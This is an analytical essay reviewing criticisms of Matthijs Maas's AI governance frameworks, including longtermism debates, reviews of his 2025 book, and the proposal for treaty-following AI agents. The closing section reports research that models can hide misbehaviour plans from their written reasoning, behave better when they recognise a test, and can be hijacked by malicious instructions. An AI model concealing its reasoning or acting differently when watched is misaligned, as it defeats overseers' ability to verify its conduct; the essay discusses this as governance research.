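The most common objection to longtermism is that it diverts attention from people suffering now. Critics raised it more forcefully in late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged much of his fortune to reducing existential risk, and a court later convicted him of fraud.

Bliss cites several of the critics. Jennifer Szalai wrote in *The New York Times* that, in this way of thinking, immediate needs seem minor compared with speculation about existential risk. In *The Boston Globe*, Emily Frey and Noah Giansiracusa suggested that the subject appeals to technology billionaires because it falls within their expertise. Émile Torres described longtermism and existential risk as dangerous ideas in *Current Affairs*. Kieran Setiya, Christine Emba and Alexander Zaitchik all criticised longtermism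 in 2022, the year the philosopher William MacAskill published a bestselling book in its favour.

These are objections to longtermism or effective altruism in general. Bliss does not cite any of them as a criticism of Maas or the Legal Priorities Project, and he complains that public critics mostly knew nothing of the movement's lawyers. He also cites Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's concern that people who study existential risk are unreceptive to some counterarguments, such as doubts about whether AI deserves priority. Cremer and Kemp are also criticising the field as a whole, but Kemp has written with Maas about centralising AI governance.

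Bliss himself makes a related criticism. He suggests that because the people in this movement are disproportionately white, male and graduates of elite universities, they may find it easier to overlook present suffering. He directs this at the whole community and considers the Project more international than most of its peers.

Members of the Project had heard this objection themselves. One of them, from Kenya, taught an eleven-week programme to about sixty law students in Nairobi. Some of the students initially found longtermism "almost ridiculous" given the poverty, hunger and corruption around them. When he surveyed them at the end, the students rated people in the far future as the cause most deserving of concern. But he was surveying his own students just after teaching them, so the result is weak evidence that the objection can be answered.

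Advocates mainly reply that an existential catastrophe would also kill people alive today, and that smaller disasters of the same kind are more likely and would probably hit the poor hardest. Bliss adds that effective altruists still gave most of their money to global health and poverty. Both points count against the charge that longtermists do not care about the living. They are a weaker answer to the complaint about attention, because a legal scholar who spends a year on existential risk cannot spend that year on housing or police violence. The Project's own method requires its members to consider what they give up in this way.

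Maas had proposed a way around the dispute while at CSER, before he joined the Project. He wrote *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) with Charlotte Stix, then the coordinator of the European Commission's expert group on AI. They argued that people who worry about today's AI and people who worry about far more capable future systems could support the same policies for different reasons. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people set aside a theoretical dispute and agree on what to do. It suits cases where the dispute is unlikely to be settled soon and the practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In AI policy, a campaigner against biased hiring software and a researcher who fears losing control of AI might both support a law that requires companies to let outsiders test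 their systems.

Stix and Maas feared that public quarrels would lead policymakers to treat AI researchers as rival interest groups. They thought this might have happened to nanotechnology after 2003, when a dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. They contrasted that dispute with the campaign by scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, who agreed on concrete goals, won over officials in Washington and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

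They also argued that the two groups' concerns overlap more than either group tends to think. Surveillance and job losses may get worse as AI improves, and a society that handles them badly will be more vulnerable to later dangers.

The proposal makes sense wherever both groups want the same policy. The historical cases support it only in part, because they suggest that unity helps but don't show that people with conflicting reasons can achieve it. The opponents of missile defence, for instance, shared a theory of nuclear deterrence. Such an agreement also would not settle who gets funding and staff when the two groups want different things. And it will not satisfy critics such as Torres, who object to the longtermist reasons themselves.

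Maas's later review, *Advanced AI Governance*, has a similar limit. He included research on present-day AI whatever its authors' politics or motives, as long as it had some bearing on the governance of advanced systems. That was generous for a divided field, but it meant that he included work on present harms for its relevance to future ones.

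## Are his frameworks too abstract, and do they overlook who holds power?

The most detailed criticism of Maas's frameworks comes from two reviews of his 2025 book, though both reviewers like its core ideas. Rayón-Viña (July 2026) thought Maas's most interesting contribution was to ask what kind of problem a regulator faces, rather than compile another general list of principles.

Chesterman praised Maas for connecting experts on civilian, military and advanced AI, who mostly work separately. He mentioned a dispute that began shortly after the book appeared, when the AI company Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense not to use its general-purpose model, Claude, for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. People who studied only military AI or only civilian AI would have struggled to understand the dispute.

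The reviewers' objections are mostly about what Maas leaves out, above all the question of who has the power to act on his advice.

### Who is "we"?

Chesterman points out that Maas starts by using "we" as shorthand and later uses it as a call to action, for example when Maas writes that "we" must get AI governance right soon. Chesterman also found more than 400 uses of "we" in the book, but that count is weak evidence, since academics often write phrases like "as we have seen". Maas explains why the world needs AI governance but says much less about why the people who could create it would want to.

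In Chesterman's account, governments and companies hold different kinds of power. Governments can regulate markets and restrict exports, but a small number of companies decide which frontier systems to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. US controls on advanced chips show that a state can still limit access to computing power. But state policy can change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some closed models, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to bring their digital laws into line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

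Chesterman quotes Maas as noting "a strong private sector dynamic", but says Maas mainly considers how companies take part in institutions run by states. Chesterman also finds Maas's discussion of regulatory capture too brief. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, explain capture as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare before public welfare. Chesterman finds it striking that Maas devotes a whole lens to the ways AI disrupts governance but barely discusses the shift of power from governments to firms.

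Rayón-Viña made a similar objection. She thought Maas diagnosed the disruption of law clearly but treated who wins and loses from each reform as a side issue. He also said little about why anyone who profits from secrecy or speed would accept limits.

Chesterman held this view before he reviewed the book. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, an essay from January 2026, he argued that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, and compared today's technology companies to the East India Company. To some extent he is criticising Maas for not sharing his main interest.

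But other evidence supports him. Industry developed nearly 90% of the most notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, is more cautious. It argues that a few mostly American firms dominate frontier models, but that the rest of the technology is more fragmented and competition could spread private power more widely over time.

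Maas has written about power elsewhere. It was one of the main considerations in his 2020 paper on centralisation with Cihon and Kemp. In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), he and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that refuse to breach treaties. They suggest that a treaty could oblige states to require the same behaviour from companies' agents, or make each state responsible for every agent that operates from its territory. Companies could also agree among themselves that their agents would take no part in industrial espionage or in lobbying aimed at regulatory capture. Maas and Olasunkanmi call the treatment of private agents a "critical question" but leave most of it for later.

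Chesterman's criticism largely holds, although it applies more to how Maas uses his framework than to the framework itself. The first of Maas's five steps for studying an AI regime is to ask who would want it and whether it is politically viable. An analyst could use that step to list the companies involved, what each controls and what each would lose. According to both reviewers, Maas does too little of this himself.

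Chesterman also complains that the book has only one substantive paragraph on the Global South and a few pages on China. Maas calls the international discussion "underinclusive", which Chesterman considers a discreet way of saying that most states are not directly involved. He concedes that his own review may have the same fault. He argues for including more countries partly out of fairness and partly because people who want to misuse AI can move to wherever the rules do not apply.

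Maas's texts contain only a partial answer. Rayón-Viña notes that Maas discusses "challenger" states such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, but these countries can afford to invest heavily in their own models. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider deals in which leading states share the benefits of AI with others, and worry that the leading states could break their promises once they were far enough ahead. Such deals concern what poorer states might receive, and do little to give them a say in the rules.

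Maas belonged to the UN AI advisory body's network of outside experts, according to LawAI's *Dr Matthijs Maas* page. Chesterman discloses that he was the body's principal researcher when it drafted its 2024 report, the source of his figures on how few states have joined the main AI initiatives. He therefore has some stake in the UN's approach, but he is frank about its limits. He writes that governments at a UN summit in 2024 had no interest in creating an ambitious new institution and no money for one.

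### Tools without a goal

Chesterman would also have liked Maas to state what AI governance should achieve. He thinks the biggest gap in global governance is the lack of red lines, especially against AI that could escape human control. He would add a basic transparency rule, so that people can always trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. He thinks existing human rights and product liability law could deal with many other problems, including bias and ordinary safety.

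In a passage Chesterman quotes, Maas avoids discussing "substantive values or goals for AI regimes" because these may change over time, and he wants to provide tools that will still be useful when they do. He has held this position for years. When he shared his thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, with effective altruists online, he described it as a set of "more general governance design frameworks" and asked readers to tell him which claims had not held up.

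Maas promises "actionable recommendations" in the abstract of *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. He means recommendations about how to regulate, which legal instruments to choose and how to design institutions.

He is also open to red lines. Chesterman reports that Maas considers them historically more effective than bans on techniques, though it is hard to specify the harm they are meant to prevent. Maas also sees growing support for keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. In *Treaty-Following AI*, he and Olasunkanmi list other restrictions that states might agree on, such as limits on attacking critical infrastructure, helping to stage coups, and running automated AI research that moves too fast to control. They still call their proposal "substance-agnostic", because people disagree so much about which goals states could accept.

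Maas's reason is a good one for detailed targets, which go out of date quickly, but it is weaker for the most basic aims, such as keeping AI under human control. Governments are unlikely to abandon that aim in ten years' time.

Leaving out the goal also causes a problem within Maas's own procedure. His fourth step is to assess how effective a group of institutions is, which requires knowing what they are supposed to achieve. The institutions could be coherent and resilient while doing nothing about the worst risks. Maas can fairly answer that the framework's users should choose the goal. But then two governments with different goals could follow all five steps and reach opposite conclusions, and the framework would not help anyone choose between them.

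### Who would do the work?

Rayón-Viña's main practical worry is that many public administrations could not use the framework. It takes analytical skill and coordination across departments, and many offices are short of specialists and under political pressure. If a city wanted face recognition in its railway stations, for example, an official would have to understand the software and how the police would use it to classify the problems properly, and then get the transport and justice departments to agree.

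Maas suggests that epistemic communities, the expert networks he discusses in connection with arms control, could help bridge the gap. Rayón-Viña replies that Maas does not explain in detail how anyone would build this capacity, or who would fund and oversee the experts who translate theory into regulation.

She also doubts that his approach makes laws much easier to draft. A law that avoids naming any technology may be too broad to work well, while a precise one may soon be obsolete. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a possible solution for treaties. Since AI agents can process very long documents, negotiators could write detailed clauses that take effect only if a particular technology arrives. They admit that governments might never agree on such a long text and that it could contain more ambiguities.

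Neither reviewer found the book easy to read. Rayón-Viña thought it had too many subheadings and became stimulating only in the fourth chapter, and Chesterman felt the footnotes sometimes threatened to overwhelm the text. Maas partly concedes this in the mock interview on his blog, criticalmaas, where he jokes about the book's size. He admits that it leaves many gaps but hopes researchers will consult the sections they need.

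Selective reading may help a scholar, but it does not solve a ministry's shortage of staff. Funding also affects who holds power, because a ministry that cannot afford its own experts may have to rely on people who work for the companies it regulates. Maas offers no real answer to this problem in these texts.

In his defence, almost any serious attempt to regulate AI needs skilled staff, and some of his tools are simple. His six kinds of problem, for example, fit on one page. Researchers could test whether these categories are usable by giving several officials the same cases and comparing how they sort them. Rayón-Viña asks more broadly for empirical research and workable negotiating strategies based on the theory.

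### Is he too hopeful about fragmented institutions?

Maas expects a fragmented system to adapt and experiment. Chesterman calls this "a very glass-half full analysis" at a time when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest point. He argues that major changes to the global order usually require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the IAEA the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can sometimes act quickly without a catastrophe on that scale, but their slow response to climate change is less encouraging.

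Governments have also been inconsistent on AI. After the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, countries on several continents set up AI safety institutes. By 2025, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs. That year's summit in Paris was about "AI Action", and many attendees thought it resembled a trade show.

Maas had addressed this kind of doubt in the December 2025 mock interview, before either review appeared. He asked himself whether he had looked at the state of the multilateral system. He answered that international governance can be effective without one comprehensive worldwide treaty, that the political conditions for governing technology have changed suddenly before and could again, and that many of the book's lessons also apply to national law.

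The first answer is correct but does not address Chesterman's objection. He doubts that states will cooperate enough in any form, and he does not insist on a single treaty. He accepts that non-binding rules can be a sensible start, since human rights law grew out of broad but weak commitments.

The second answer is stronger because it fits Chesterman's own history of crises. If a crisis can suddenly make cooperation possible, it helps to have designs ready. The two writers still disagree, largely about time. Small groups of like-minded experts and governments may need years to settle a norm, though neither writer can show how many, and Chesterman fears that everyone else may not have that long.

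As for national law, it is a useful fallback, but it would be a modest result for a book about global institutions.

### Can an AI agent follow a treaty?

The most technical criticism concerns the paper *Treaty-Following AI*. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists it among the work that followed Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for AI agents that obey national law. Maas and Olasunkanmi extend the idea to agents that governments use. Such an agent would follow its instructions unless they required breaching a designated treaty.

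They hope this would solve two problems. Treaties often need inspections, which can expose military secrets. And an agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty to help that government. Other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith.

To show how a treaty-following agent might work, they describe a process that uses a model's written reasoning. Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on power grids, and an official tells an agent to probe a neighbouring country's grid for weaknesses. The agent would go through these steps:

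1. Notice that the task might breach the treaty.
2. Find the relevant clause and consider plausible readings of it, such as whether probing counts as an attack.
3. If the text is unclear, consult any other sources the treaty allows, such as rulings by an arbitral body, and rank the readings.
4. Judge whether the risk of a breach is acceptable under the treaty or those rulings.
5. Refuse if the risk is too high, and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

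Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that this confuses generated text with control over what an agent can do. An agent combines a language model with ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. If that software has no permission to connect to the power grid, the agent can't connect, whatever the model writes. A model that reasons about the treaty might produce either a refusal or the forbidden command. Osmond and Jego therefore regard the process as "merely advanced prompt engineering".

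Maas and Olasunkanmi blur this distinction by describing the treaty as an "infrastructural" constraint, although the process they set out depends on the model's own output. They acknowledge that attackers can hijack agents with malicious instructions. A hijacked model might write a legal excuse for breaking the treaty.

But Osmond and Jego leave out most of the original paper's caveats. Maas and Olasunkanmi present the process as a minimal version and do not claim it is the most robust one. They suggest that developers could also train models to comply, or have several agents debate or vote. They consider today's agents too brittle for direct use and want independent human experts to keep the final say on what a treaty means. They mention guardrails and kill switches that work while an agent is running, but only to argue that governments control their agents closely enough to be legally responsible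 for them. Making such controls part of the design would answer much of the objection.

Access controls can block a connection to a particular network, but they cannot determine whether an export is for peaceful use. That depends on the circumstances, so a person or system still has to interpret the treaty.

Osmond and Jego also claim that a language model cannot weigh legal risk because it only predicts the next token, or piece of text. They make much the same objection to guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the European Commission and Singapore. This claim is weaker, because how a system produces an answer does not determine whether it is right. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The entries received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect,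 although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation.

Maas and Olasunkanmi also say that an agent would follow a treaty only in "a thin, functional sense", and they do not assume that it thinks like a judge. Governments could test agents until they accepted how the agents applied the treaty, much as people assess human judges by the consistency of their rulings.

A better objection, found in their own paper, is that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and what they accept as legally binding. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers. Further questioning showed that, instead of using that method, they had relied on a general literature search that included reports by non-profit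 organisations. Other researchers found that penalising a model during training for openly planning to misbehave can teach it to leave the plan out of its written reasoning. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test. This would be a serious problem for a treaty between rivals, who would have to trust each other's agents when nobody was watching. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that their proposal depends on further research into such problems.

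They also propose a legal safeguard that would hold each government responsible for what its agents do without making the agents legal persons. Otherwise an agent might reason that the treaty binds only states, and that it is neither a state nor acting for one. But this safeguard works only if other governments can detect a breach. They would soon notice if an agent failed to deliver technology that its government had promised, but they might not find out for years if a government used agents for banned research inside its own networks.
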